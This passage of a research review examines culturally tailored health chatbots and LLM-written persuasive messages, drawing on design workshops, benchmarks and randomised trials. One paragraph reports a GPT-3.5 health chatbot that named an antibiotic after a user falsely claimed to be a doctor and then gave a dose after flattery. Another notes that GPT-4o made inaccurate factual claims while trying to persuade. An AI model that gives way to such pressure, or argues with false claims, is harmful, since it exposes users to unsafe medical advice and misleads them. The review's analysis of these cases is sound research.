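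Raters found the AI's version of the first exercise they read more culturally relevant than the psychologist's (p = 0.02). They found no difference in relevance on the second, and they rated the versions about equally acceptable for both exercises. One psychologist doesn't represent the whole profession, but the result makes it hard to argue that such adaptation always needs days of expert work. Whether the adaptation was worth doing is still unknown, because nobody rated a plain translation.

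Both of these studies asked whether a text suited the group. Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026), in *CCBENCH*, asked whether models can adapt to people who follow some of their culture's norms and not others. They invented 60 patients from six cultures, among them Afghan, Nepali and Maori, and decided at random which of the culture's values each patient held. A norm could depend on several values. Hesitating to ask a doctor questions, for example, depended on respect for authority and on politeness. If $A_k(v)$ is +1 when patient $k$ holds value $v$ and −1 when they don't, the patient's attitude to norm $N$ is the average over the set $V_N$ of values behind it:

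$$\mu_k(N) = \frac{1}{|V_N|}\sum_{v \in V_N} A_k(v)$$

The patient follows the norm if the average is positive, avoids it if the average is negative, and is neutral if it is zero. Someone who respects authority but doesn't care about politeness is therefore neutral about asking questions. Each patient then had 18 conversations that revealed these attitudes without naming a country, and asked 52 questions taken from health forums. Another model checked whether the answers suited the patient.

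| What GPT-5.2 had | Suited norms the patient followed | Suited norms the patient avoided |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 3.5% | 47.3% |
| Earlier conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% |
| Earlier conversations and an instruction to look for cultural cues | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| A full statement of the patient's norms | 22.2% | 50.9% |

The right-hand column hardly changes because an answer that ignores culture will often suit someone who avoids their culture's norms. The model mostly failed to accommodate people who follow their culture's norms, even when it was given those exact norms. This is the opposite of stereotyping. A designer who adds a cultural label or even a detailed description to a prompt therefore can't assume that the advice will change much. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) reports a similar failure in conversations that hint at the user's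 background through cues such as personal names.

The percentages are rough, and the improvement from one row to the next is more reliable than the absolute levels. A model wrote the checklists, and GPT-5.2 graded all the answers, including its own. Its grades matched those of two human annotators on 64% and 62% of a sample of 50 answers, though the annotators agreed with each other on only 74%. A sensible answer about a rash also doesn't need to address every norm the patient holds.

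These results are hard to reconcile with the clear gains that Xie and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different things. Chinese American readers can find a reply warmer and more Chinese because it mentions filial piety, even if its practical advice is unchanged. In Resnicow's terms, the raters may have been responding partly to the surface, while the checklists measured changes in the advice itself.

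### Retrieving examples written for the community

In *Cultural Adaptation and Evaluation of LLM-Driven Mental Health Conversational Agents*, Xie (2025) then built a system that draws on a database rather than relying on what the model already associates with a culture. Xie worked with experts to compile the database, which contains difficulties that Chinese American carers commonly face and examples of culturally responsive replies. For example, if a woman writes that her brothers expect her to give up her job to look after their father, the system could retrieve an entry about family expectations, and the model would use that entry and its sample reply to write its answer.

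This is still group tailoring, because the chatbot uses the same database for every Chinese American carer. But it is more selective than a standing instruction to respect Chinese culture, because material about family duty is added to the prompt when the user raises a related subject, and a question about hospital bills need not trigger it.

In studies, Chinese American and Latino carers rated this system's replies as more culturally responsive and more empathic than those of an agent with cultural prompting or an unadapted agent. Xie then ran a randomised study in which Chinese American carers used either the adapted or the unadapted agent. The adapted agent improved their emotional wellbeing in the short term. It also scored higher for cultural competence and therapeutic alliance, the sense that client and therapist are working together, and its users were more willing to recommend it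 within their community.

This is better evidence than ratings of ready-made replies, because people used the agent and then reported how they felt. It also compares an adapted agent with an unadapted one, which Langevin and colleagues did not quite do. The outcomes are still feelings and opinions soon after use, and a carer can feel better without coping any differently.

Another possible reason for the retrieval system's success is that good examples seem to improve a model's replies whatever they are about. *Large Language Model-Powered Conversational Agent Delivering Problem-Solving Therapy (PST) for Family Caregivers* (2025), which did not study culture, tested four versions of a chatbot with 28 carers, and the versions that used retrieval and examples chosen by clinicians did best. A fair test of cultural retrieval would therefore give the unadapted agent a database of equally good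 replies without the cultural content.

### Longer trials that measured behaviour

Most of the trials that followed people for months and asked about their behaviour used older animated agents with scripted dialogue. In a pilot for the COMPASS project in California, King, Bickmore and colleagues (2013) gave inactive adults aged 55 and over, nearly all of them Latino, a bilingual animated adviser at a community centre. The adviser talked with them about walking and commented on the steps their pedometers had recorded. After four months, the 20 or so people with the adviser reported walking about 250 minutes a week more than before, while a similar number on a waiting list reported about 27 minutes more. Pedometer readings also showed an increase.

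The full COMPASS trial (King, Campero and colleagues, 2020) compared the animated adviser with trained human advisers from the community. It followed 245 people, almost all Latino, for a year. Walking rose by about 154 minutes a week with the animated adviser and 132 with the human advisers, and the researchers concluded that the software was not meaningfully less effective. This result is encouraging for health services that can't afford enough human advisers.

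Gabby is an animated character that advises young African American women on their health before pregnancy. Jack, Bickmore and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 528 women either to Gabby or to a letter that listed their health risks and encouraged them to see a clinician. After six months, women in the Gabby group reported acting on about 50% of their risks, compared with about 43% in the letter group.

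An agent adapted to a community can change what people do, or at least what they report doing, for longer than a single session. But neither COMPASS nor the Gabby trial included an unadapted agent; the comparisons were with a waiting list, human advisers and a letter. Both agents also tailored their advice to the individual, COMPASS using each person's step counts and Gabby using each woman's own list of risks. Regular feedback on their own walking could plausibly have led people to walk more, so an Anglo-American adviser with the same pedometer data might have worked just as well.

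A trial that measured the effect of cultural adaptation alone would have to be large. In the COMPASS pilot, changes in walking among people with the adviser had a standard deviation of about 250 minutes a week. With that much variation, a trial would need about 400 people per version, or 800 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting an extra 50 minutes of walking a week from adaptation. That is more than three times the size of the full COMPASS trial.

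## Interviews and design workshops with the communities addressed

Designers have to decide what an adapted agent will say before anyone can test it. Murali and colleagues based Raveena's arguments on a national average. Other designers ask the people the agent will address, using interviews, focus groups or participatory design, in which future users help make the design decisions. Participants can explain what bothers them about a draft and write something better, which they can't do on a rating scale.

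### An agent for Black churches

In *Community-Based Cultural Tailoring of Virtual Agents*, O'Leary, Stowell and colleagues (2020) worked with a network of 30 predominantly Black churches around Boston to design animated agents that promote healthy habits. They held 22 focus groups with churchgoers and used three of them to design the agents.

In the first workshop, participants named health problems an agent might help with and invented characters for the agent. They could draw a character, describe it on a worksheet or explain it aloud. They wanted an agent that not only looked Black but also shared their faith and could talk about it as they did.

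In the second workshop, participants rewrote an existing health conversation, including the user's menu of replies. In one new line, the agent admits that starting is hard but promises that "with perseverance and prayer we can get through this". One new menu option was "Blessings to you". A designer could have guessed that churchgoers would want some scripture, but not how much. Of the 71 lines participants wrote for the agent, 49 had no religious content.

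Some participants doubted that one version would suit everyone in a church. One warned that people new to the faith might feel "a bit intimidated" by a lot of scripture. The group proposed that the agent either ask each user whether they wanted religious content or use more of it with people who picked replies like "Praise the Lord". Both proposals adapt the agent to each member, though the participants had come to design a version for their group.

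O'Leary and colleagues then wrote a religious script, had church members check it, and compared it with a secular one. Six members of Black Protestant churches, aged 30 to 74, each talked for about ten minutes to two characters, one promoting exercise and the other fruit and vegetables. One character used the religious script and the other the secular one, with the order and pairing randomised. All six participants said they would rather continue with the religious agent, one because "she's talking my language".

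All six participants preferred the religious agent. Random choices would produce that result only once in 64 studies, so the preference is probably real among people like them. But the agents differed in more than religion. The religious agent was a fellow church member who described her own experience and invited the user to pray at the end, while the secular agent presented the same advice as things that had helped other people. One participant complained that the secular agent felt clinical: "I don't need a clinician, I need help, a friend." So a friendly secular agent might have suited her too.

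### A community that would rather not be persuaded

In *Development of a culturally targeted chatbot to inform living kidney donor candidates*, Gordon, Gacki-Smith and colleagues (2024) adapted a scripted chatbot called Gia for people of African ancestry who are thinking of donating a kidney. Gia explains the genetic test for risk variants of a gene called *APOL1*. About 13% of Black Americans carry two of these variants, a combination associated with kidney failure. The team set up a community advisory board to review the project as it developed. Its nine members included a kidney donor, two transplant recipients and leaders of community organisations. Another 54 people tried Gia for eight minutes and discussed it in ten focus groups.

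Community members asked for many changes that an outsider would have struggled to foresee. Several people found the reply buttons "I see" and "Okay" curt, so the team replaced them with "That makes sense" and "I understand". The board wanted every user to see how long doctors had known about the gene, because making that answer optional could look like hiding something. Focus groups liked learning that the variants evolved in Africa as protection against sleeping sickness, but members of the board and focus groups asked the team to cut an explanation that the ancestors of modern Europeans had left Africa before then.

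Participants also disliked comparisons between Black and White people's risks, which are common in what Kreuter and colleagues call evidential strategies. One woman said such figures give "a negative connotation to who I am as a Black person". Statistics meant to make a disease feel relevant could also make readers feel inferior.

Participants also wanted Gia to inform people and not push them towards testing. One woman said it shouldn't feel "like it's a campaign". But one man thought Gia should try to convince people that having a risk variant is nothing bad, and several participants wanted stories from Black donors that might encourage others to donate. Still, designers who ask a community how to persuade its members should be prepared for them to say they would rather decide for themselves. *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (Peters, Espinoza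 and colleagues, 2025) reports a related worry from a workshop with health professionals in Argentina, who discussed "how easy it would be for empathy to be abused" to sell people services they don't need.

### Where "culture" stops being useful

Peters and colleagues held eight workshops with 108 people in Peru, Argentina and Latin American communities in Britain. They wanted to find out where a health chatbot might misjudge the local culture. Participants made up stories about simple drawings of health conversations, which let them use their own experience without revealing it.

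Many of the stories were about money, distant clinics and pharmacies without medicine. A woman from the Andean highlands described wives who live with their in-laws, where the older relatives see no reason to give birth in a health centre. A participant in Lima said that clinics turn away older people who arrive without their adult children. That practice reflects a belief about family duty, but it is also a barrier to treatment. A chatbot that tells an older patient to go to the clinic alone is giving bad advice, whether or not the problem is classed as cultural.

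Peters and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that recommends an electric air filter to someone with asthma whose windows have no glass and whose power often fails. The user would conclude that the chatbot knows nothing about life there, although the mistake is about infrastructure and money. They argue that designers should consider culture together with economics, politics and geography. Their framework covers the individual, their relationships and the wider systems around them, from transport to climate. The framework is a good list of things to ask about, but it is too broad to help a designer decide what to leave out.

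The same problem affects how people judge an agent. *Beyond the Rubric* (2025) examines how a reproductive-health chatbot from Mumbai performs on HealthBench, a set of health questions with grading criteria. It attributes some of the mismatches to culture and others to differences in how countries organise and pay for care.

An apparent cultural preference can also reflect unequal power. In *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), a community health worker in rural India says of family planning, "If the husband agrees, then the whole family becomes easy to work with." A designer could interpret this as collectivism and write an agent that appeals to the family. That agent might well persuade more people, but partly by relying on the husband's authority over his wife's decision.

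Communities don't agree on whether an agent should respect community norms. In *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), women in Pakistan who used a menstrual-health chatbot valued it because it contradicted myths they had heard from relatives and let them ask questions in private. But Bangladeshi focus groups in *`Socheton'* (2025) wanted reproductive-health material to fit the community's sentiments. Some participants were disappointed when a health worker recommended menstrual cups over homemade cloth napkins, though they accepted that cups are good products if the family approves. A daughter and her mother-in-law would probably give a designer different answers, and the designer has to choose which to follow.

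*Current Practice and Expert Perspectives on Cultural Adaptations of Digital Health Interventions* (Nittas, Chavez and Daniore, 2025) reports interviews with 15 researchers who had adapted apps, websites and online training. Many had defined the target culture by intuition or common knowledge, and one adapted a programme because the funder suggested it. They had no systematic method for choosing what to change, except when the original programme came with instructions. Too little adaptation might achieve nothing, and too much could exclude people who would otherwise have benefited.

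### Disagreement inside a group

*Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)* (Nadarzynski, Knights and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,287 people in the UK about sexual-health chatbots and interviewed 41 of them, nearly all from ethnic minorities. Some interviewees thought chatbots' lack of cultural awareness was a weakness, while others thought it made chatbots fair to everyone.

They also disagreed about whether a chatbot should ask for their ethnicity. One interviewee was happy to answer if the chatbot explained that some communities are at higher risk. Another said that sexual behaviour predicts risk much better than "the colour of my skin", and most interviewees agreed that chatbots should focus on behaviour. This is an objection to group tailoring from the people it is supposed to help, and it is also practical advice, because a chatbot that asks about condom use has less need to guess risk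 from ethnicity.

Similarly, ethnic groups in the survey did not differ significantly in how comfortable they felt telling a chatbot about their health, identity or background. People's attitudes to sexual-health chatbots predicted their comfort much better than ethnicity did. However, about 60% of the sample were in their twenties, and ethnic differences might be larger among older people. One interviewee doubted that older Catholic Ecuadorians were ready to use chatbots, while a Colombian interviewee thought the stigma around sexually transmitted infections there was a good reason to prefer a machine.

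### Who sits on the panel

Participation can remove stereotypes that a designer would have missed. Of the people who tried Gia, 94% agreed that its wording was free of stereotypes, but only 63% agreed that it was culturally sensitive to ethnic minority communities, the lowest score of the nine statements they rated. Avoiding offence was evidently easier than making people feel that the chatbot suited them. The team kept revising Gia between focus groups, so these percentages combine opinions of several versions.

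A panel can object only to what its members notice, as the reactions to the breast-screening chatbot's name showed. Panel members may also differ from the people the agent most needs to reach. Of Gia's 54 testers, 31 had given or received a kidney, and 70% had a degree. Someone who distrusts hospitals too much to consider donating is unlikely to join such a group. O'Leary and colleagues used church leaders to recruit participants for their comparison of the two scripts. This recruitment method probably favoured committed members over the newcomers who might find scripture intimidating.

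The chatbot from Mumbai has a similar gap. In *Kya family planning after marriage hoti hai?*, Deva, Ramani and colleagues (2025) studied how the Myna Mahila Foundation, a charity, developed it with help from women it recruited from a poor migrant community. The 18 women whose details they list include Hindus, Muslims and a Buddhist, but all were married and had at least ten years of schooling. Unmarried women may have different questions and stronger reasons for secrecy. Someone asked the chatbot how a 15-year-old girl would do family planning.

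Even a representative panel would reflect the views of one place at one time. *Investigating Opportunities for Crowdsourcing in Church-Based Health Interventions* (Stowell, O'Leary et al., 2020) treats each church as having its own culture, so approval from one congregation may not carry over to the next. A script that suits a church today may also sound dated in ten years. Another study from the same project, *Examining the Intersections of Race, Religion & Community Technologies* (O'Leary, Stowell et al., 2021), found tension between tradition and modernisation and argued that researchers need to consider how communities change.

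Panels also rarely have the final say. Some of Gia's testers wanted it to explain whether someone with two risk variants could still donate. The team left this out so that the kidney specialist could discuss it with each patient. That decision is medically reasonable, but potential donors probably want this answer most, and participants had asked for openness. The experts interviewed by Nittas and colleagues said that users often join only after the team has decided what to change. By then changes may be expensive. One expert faced a bill of $6,000 for changing a few words in a digital tool.

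### When a language model writes the answers

A panel can check all of Gia's script in advance, but not the answers of the Mumbai chatbot, which runs on GPT-4. Myna first paid the women to compile questions for fine-tuning a model, then switched to retrieval. In the final system, a model translates the user's question from Hinglish (Hindi in Roman letters, mixed with English) into English, and the software retrieves passages from Myna's medical documents. GPT-4 then answers in the role of an experienced Indian gynaecologist, and a final step replaces medical terms with local words.

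Deva and colleagues analysed 2,118 questions and answers from about three months of testing. Myna had asked the women to concentrate on family planning, pregnancy and menstrual health, but they also asked about anatomy, relationships and other subjects. Nobody could have approved the answers to these questions in advance. The women could influence the documents and instructions, and health professionals could check answers afterwards, but the model generated the wording of each answer.

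Instructions can also fail. Participants in Latin America insisted that a health chatbot shouldn't prescribe drugs. The one they tried, based on the older GPT-3.5, at first refused to recommend a treatment to a participant in Córdoba. It named an antibiotic after the participant said they were a doctor, and gave a daily dose after some flattery. Newer models may be harder to fool, but a community can't rely on an agreement that an agent won't prescribe unless the software can keep to it.

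A model can also misunderstand what people in the community say. In the Pakistani design workshops, women said "after marriage" when they meant pregnancy. According to *Between Myths and Metaphors* (2025), conversational agents often handle simple exchanges on sexual health but fail when people use euphemisms or local expressions. A panel can list some of these terms, but not all of them.

Peters and colleagues suggest that agents should imitate cultures less and learn about each person through respectful conversation. An agent that can ask what a user means by "after marriage" doesn't need a complete list of euphemisms. But this approach depends on users being willing to explain, and a woman who chose a euphemism out of embarrassment may not be.

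### Finding out whether participation works

The church project then built a phone app, Church Connect, with health coaching, announcements from the pastor and a wall for posting prayers. *Techno-spiritual Engagement* reports that 25 members of two churches were highly satisfied with the app in a four-week pilot. For *Community Dynamics in Technospiritual Interventions*, O'Leary, Parmar and colleagues (2022) interviewed 17 users, who wanted closer ties with other members but also privacy and discretion. Those wishes can conflict when someone asks the congregation to pray about an illness. The pilot didn't compare Church Connect with an ordinary health app, so it can't show whether the religious features improved anyone's health or kept people using the app.

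Usage records can mislead too. The women who tested the Mumbai chatbot were paid to do so, partly on Myna's premises. Nearly 1,900 of the 2,118 questions to the chatbot came between 6 a.m. and noon. Deva and colleagues suggest that this was when the women had time to themselves, but it may reflect their working hours. Because the women were paid, the records also can't show how many would use the chatbot unpaid.

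To measure what participation adds, researchers would have to compare an agent designed with a community to one that outsiders designed with similar time and money. The experts interviewed by Nittas and colleagues said that rigorous trials are rare even for finished adaptations, because money runs out and community members are hard to keep in a long study.

A simpler method is to test one cultural element at a time. In *Designing with Culture*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain showed 61 community health workers in rural India chatbots with identical health content but four different approaches to social norms, including a neutral one and one that appealed to authority. This separates the effect of the approach from the effect of the advice, which the church study didn't do. But the study measured the health workers' trust and preferences, and the families they visit might react differently.

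## Experiments comparing generic, group-tailored and individual messages

Whether tailoring is worth the effort of holding workshops depends on how much better a tailored message works than a generic one sent to everyone. The laboratory experiments on coaches such as Catalina and Raveena had no generic version, so they did not test this. Language models make the comparison easier, because the same model can write messages for the reader's own group, messages for a different group and generic messages.

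### Donation appeals for 24 groups

Caffier and colleagues tested all three types of message. Each participant saw six posts, styled like posts on X, from six American cancer charities. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. Each set of three contained one generic, one matched and one mismatched post. Participants then divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves.

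The matched posts were written for the reader's own combination of age, gender, politics and religiosity. The mismatched posts were written for someone with the opposite labels, so an older, religious, right-wing man saw posts meant for young, non-religious, left-wing women. Real targeting errors are usually milder, since a system that gets someone's religion wrong may still get their age right.

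Matched posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones in Study 1 (658 participants), but they did in Study 2 (642 participants). The table shows the results of Study 2.

| Post | Share of bonus donated | Rated persuasiveness, GPT-4.5 posts (1–7) | Rated persuasiveness, human posts (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 13.7% | 4.93 | 4.53 |
| Generic | 11.1% | 4.94 | 4.40 |
| Mismatched | 11.0% | 4.55 | 4.44 |

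The extra donation comes to about a quarter of a cent per post. It doesn't show that matching made anyone more generous, because participants saw all six posts on one page and could have given more to a matched post by giving less to the others.

The two studies used the same GPT-4.5 posts but different human writers. In Study 1, the writers were 16 people with academic training in behavioural science, who wrote for groups they mostly didn't belong to. In Study 2, 164 ordinary Americans wrote for people like themselves, and the writers of the ten most successful posts each won $10. Caffier and colleagues think matching worked better in Study 2 because these writers knew their audience.

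If so, matching should have helped the human posts more than GPT-4.5's posts, which had not changed. The researchers found no significant difference of that kind in donations. Chance is a simpler explanation. Among people who donated, matched posts received a larger share of the money than mismatched ones, by 3.8 percentage points in Study 1 (95% interval 0.3 to 7.3) and 8.3 points in Study 2 (3.3 to 13.2). The intervals overlap, and a true gap of about five points could have produced both results.

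The ratings showed a clearer disadvantage for mismatched posts. Participants in both studies rated GPT-4.5's mismatched posts as less persuasive than its generic ones, by about a third of a standard deviation in Study 1. Mismatching did not significantly lower the ratings of human posts in either study. Caffier and colleagues write that mismatched posts again did worse than generic ones in Study 2, but donations were practically equal for the two.

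GPT-4.5's matched posts did no better than its generic ones, and its mismatched posts did worse. This would happen if the model exaggerated how groups differ. In the earlier worked example, if a writer places each group twice as far from the overall average as it really is, the message has a mismatch of 100 with the right group, the same as a generic message, and 260 with the wrong one. Human writers may have adapted their posts less, so mismatching would have hurt those posts less. This experiment can't confirm that explanation, which depends on how stereotyped the model's wording was.

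The accuracy a designer needs when guessing people's labels also varies widely across these results. In the worked example, tailoring to guessed labels is worthwhile only if at least 75% of guesses are right. With Study 2's donations, the threshold would be about 4%, because a mismatched post raised almost as much as a generic one. With the ratings of GPT-4.5's posts, no level of accuracy would be enough, because even correctly matched posts did no better than generic ones. Caffier and colleagues recommend generic appeals when the data are unreliable, which is sensible, since a generic post did no worse than a mismatched one on any of these measures.

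### Political messages based on labels

An earlier and larger experiment found no benefit from matching messages to readers. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write a 200-word message for each of 8,587 people while they took a survey. Some messages used one to nine of the reader's demographic and political attributes, some used incorrect attributes, and some used none. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved readers compared with a control group.

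| Issue | Matched | Generic | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

On average, the generic message did best, although its lead over the matched message could be due to chance (p = 0.23). That p-value implies that matching did between 3.6 points worse and 0.8 points better, so if GPT-4's tailoring helped at all, it probably helped by less than a point. Mismatched messages were half as persuasive as generic ones (p = 0.016). We can learn little from the results on renewable energy, because most participants already supported it and no message changed their views.

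Messages based on one attribute of the reader did about as well as messages based on nine. More attributes should describe a reader better, so either the extra information was irrelevant to these issues or GPT-4 couldn't use it. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the model may lack accurate information about what narrow groups believe, or may reduce each group to its most common opinion and write something that puts off anyone who doesn't hold it. The best argument for a policy such as sanctioning China may also be the same for every reader.

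Readers hardly noticed the tailoring. Those who received matched messages were about four percentage points more likely than other readers to think the message would persuade someone "somewhat similar" to them. People aged 46 and over responded better to matched messages than younger people did, but the researchers examined several subgroups, so this result needs to be replicated.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also compared generic and matched messages from GPT-4. They ran one experiment with 1,862 Americans on immigration and another with 1,819 on whether teachers' political views belong in the classroom. The matched messages drew on demographic and political facts about each reader, and every message argued against the reader's existing view. Generic and matched messages each shifted attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, with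 no clear difference between them.

The experiments could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 to 2 points or more. The messages' whole effect was only 2.5 to 4 points, so matching could have made them a third more persuasive without the experiments detecting it. The result therefore rules out a large benefit from matching but not a modest one.

Argyle and colleagues also reduced each message to a one-sentence summary to check what GPT-4 had changed. The generic and matched versions made largely the same arguments in different words. The researchers wanted this so that neither version would have better arguments, but it also means that the matched messages were mostly a surface adaptation. Raveena's designers gave her a different reason to exercise, and these experiments provide little evidence about that kind of change. However, GPT-4 had instructions to make the strongest case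 for each particular reader and still produced much the same case each time, perhaps because that case really was the strongest for most people.

### Adding the reader's own reasons

Group labels may be too crude for a model to use. Hackenburg and colleagues instead tailored conversations to individuals, giving models each person's rating of an opinion and reasons for it, plus nine more facts about the person in the later experiments. Almost 77,000 British adults took part. The researchers also varied many other features of the conversations, so the effect of tailoring can be compared directly with the effects of those features.

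| Change | Points of persuasion added |
|---|---|
| Giving the model data about the person | 0.43 |
| Choosing among replies with a reward model, for commercial models | 0.63 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing among replies with a reward model, for open models | 2.32 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

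The 95% interval for personal data runs from 0.22 to 0.64 points, so the benefit is probably real. But the average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, and personal data account for about a twentieth of that. No method of using the data added more than one point. Each extra factual claim in a conversation went with a gain of about 0.3 points, so knowing a person's reasons in advance was worth about as much as one or two more claims. (The claims didn't have to be true. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions.)

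One of the eight prompts instructed the model to connect the issue to the audience's core moral values, which comes close to deep adaptation. It did significantly worse than a prompt that simply instructed the model to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to values may have taken up space that the model could have used for evidence.

The figure of 0.43 points measures the value of having personal data before a conversation, not the value of adapting during it, because the models without that data could still respond to what people wrote. The conversations lasted seven turns on average. Someone who opposes a policy because of its cost is likely to say so by the second turn, and both models can then use that information. Advance information might help more with a leaflet or an advert, which can't respond to the reader. However, the two experiments with single messages used only labels, so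 they don't show whether it does.

### Experiments that found a benefit

Several studies have found more support for tailoring, but not all of them compare a tailored message with an untailored one from the same source.

The debating experiment by Salvi and colleagues is the best known. People who debated GPT-4 when it had their six labels had about 80% higher odds of moving towards their opponent than people who debated another human. That gap combines any effect of the labels with GPT-4's other advantages over the average human debater. Without the labels, GPT-4's advantage was smaller and not statistically significant. This suggests that the labels helped but doesn't establish it, because a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other. Caffier and colleagues later cited the experiment as evidence that tailored messages beat generic ones, while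 Yazan and colleagues described it as GPT-4 outperforming humans.

Yazan and colleagues point out a similar problem in other work. In a well-known experiment, conversations with a language model weakened belief in conspiracy theories, but the model tailored every persuasive conversation to the participant, so the experiment can't show what tailoring contributed. Lin and colleagues ran three political experiments in which all participants received tailored answers, and personalisation ranked as the most effective strategy in a later analysis. When they added an untailored group in a fourth experiment, they found no significant difference between tailored and untailored answers.

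Tailoring messages to personality has also produced positive results. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT adapt adverts, health messages and political appeals to psychological profiles. According to *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), people found these messages more persuasive than unpersonalised ones and were willing to pay or donate more. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reports four studies in which political adverts worked better when they suited the reader's personality.

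These messages use a person's own answers to a questionnaire, which are more specific to that person than demographic labels. Even so, everyone with the same personality score could receive the same advert. Some of the evidence also consists of people's ratings of the messages, and readers may call an advert persuasive because they like its style, without changing their minds about the policy.

The advantage of targeted messages also does not seem to depend on people being unaware of the targeting. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which pop-ups warned readers that an advert might be targeting their personality. Despite the warnings, the targeted adverts remained more persuasive than the others. Resentment at being targeted is therefore unlikely to explain why matched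 messages fail in other studies, at least when the tailoring is as subtle as a change of style.

Tappin and colleagues (2023) made the most direct case for targeting by group in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*. They tested existing political adverts on a sample of Americans, then used machine learning on the results, rather than guesses about what a group would like, to work out which advert most persuaded each kind of person. In a new sample, showing people the advert predicted to suit them was at least 70% more persuasive on average than the alternative strategies, which included showing everyone the best single advert. They found no evidence that targeting by more than one attribute increased this advantage.

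Targeting helped mainly on one of the two issues. Adverts on universal basic income persuaded people however the researchers chose them, but an immigration policy gained clear support only with targeted adverts. Tailoring by group can therefore beat a good generic message when the designer has data on which messages work for which groups. The study tested ways of choosing among finished adverts, so it doesn't show whether a language model can write a suitable one from a group label.

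### Relevant circumstances and irrelevant ones

Two experiments from 2026 gave a chatbot personal details and kept its arguments the same, with opposite results.

In *Annie, Are You Okay*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 American investors to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. GPT-5.4 then argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, and participants ranked the companies again. Some participants talked to a version that matched its style to their personality, for instance by using exclamation marks with extraverts. Others talked to a version that connected each argument to their circumstances and values, a version that did both, or a version that did neither.

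Tailoring to participants' circumstances raised the share who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. Tailoring the style raised it from 40.8% to 53.3%, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Participants did not rate the tailored versions as more trustworthy, likeable or intelligent, so satisfaction ratings alone would not have revealed the effect.

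This is the largest benefit of tailoring in any of these experiments, partly because the researchers chose three companies of similar merit, so a small nudge could reverse their order. Participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each company, and those ratings moved towards the chatbot's recommendation by the same amount with and without tailoring. On a scale from 0 to 4, tailoring increased total change in the rankings by 0.70 points but movement towards the chatbot's ranking by only 0.50, so some of the extra change was not towards the chatbot's ranking.

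Even the untailored version had each participant's ranking of the companies and their reasons for it, so it was far from generic. The tailored version added a long list of labels (including age group, ethnicity, occupation, location and income) and the person's values. Labels can apparently still make a difference when an agent already has someone's reasons, although the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the values.

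Yazan and colleagues found the reverse with their assistant, which argued that experts had asked for too much money to cover the risks of a flood barrier. Among the 407 participants, the plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts most. Explaining the same arguments through a participant's job or hobby weakened that effect by about seven points on a 100-point scale, and a warm tone weakened it by a similar amount. An assistant that was both warm and tailored reduced confidence about as much as the plain one.

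These changes in confidence did not carry over to decisions. With every assistant, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it.

One difference between the two experiments is whether the personal details were relevant to the decision. A person's age affects how long they can hold a share, and their income affects how much they can afford to lose. Working as a nurse and playing chess have no bearing on how much a city should set aside for floods. Mentioning such details made the answers about 21 words longer without adding any information about the budget. Yazan and colleagues suggest that this padding diluted the arguments, and once they controlled for length and readability, the separate effects of tailoring and warmth were no longer significant. Their assistant also announced that it was tailoring its answer, with the words "Let me explain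 it based on your background", which may have struck people as a sales technique.

If a label's usefulness depends on its relevance to the subject, knowing someone's age would help much more with advice about pensions than with an argument about NATO. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, and nobody has yet varied relevance on its own.

### Five days of personal data

In the earlier worked example, an agent that learns about one person soon fits that person better than any version tailored to a group could. Akbulut and colleagues tested whether people respond to this kind of learning. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day about their relationships. One version had no information about them beyond the current conversation, another had a summary of a long questionnaire they had filled in, and a third had summaries of their previous conversations.

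As the days passed, people felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent and useful, to the same extent with all three versions. After the first session, people were less inclined to follow advice from the two personalised versions than from the version with no personal data, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The gap then narrowed, especially for the version based on the questionnaire.

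Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people find it intrusive when a chatbot has information about them before they have got to know it. That can't be the whole explanation, because on the first day the third version had no previous conversations to draw on, only an instruction to personalise its answers. The instruction itself apparently made the advice less welcome, perhaps by leading the chatbot to give too much weight to what people had just told it.

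These chatbots gave advice and did not argue for a position, so the study doesn't measure persuasion. Still, it is evidence against the idea that an agent's influence necessarily grows as it gets to know someone, at least within a week. The researchers also counted the personal details in people's messages and found that disclosures increased faster with the chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. If that result holds up, such a chatbot would gradually build a much richer profile than any questionnaire provides.

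### Is one message best for everyone?

Many of these results fit the view that a strong generic message leaves little for tailoring to add. The argument is easiest to see in symbols. Let $\tau_m(g)$ be how far message $m$ moves the average member of group $g$, and $w_g$ the group's share of the audience. With perfect knowledge of these effects, the most that group tailoring can add is

$$\sum_g w_g \max_m \tau_m(g) \;-\; \max_m \sum_g w_g\, \tau_m(g)$$

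In the first term, each group receives its own best message, and in the second, everybody receives the message that does best overall. If the same message is best in every group, the difference is zero.

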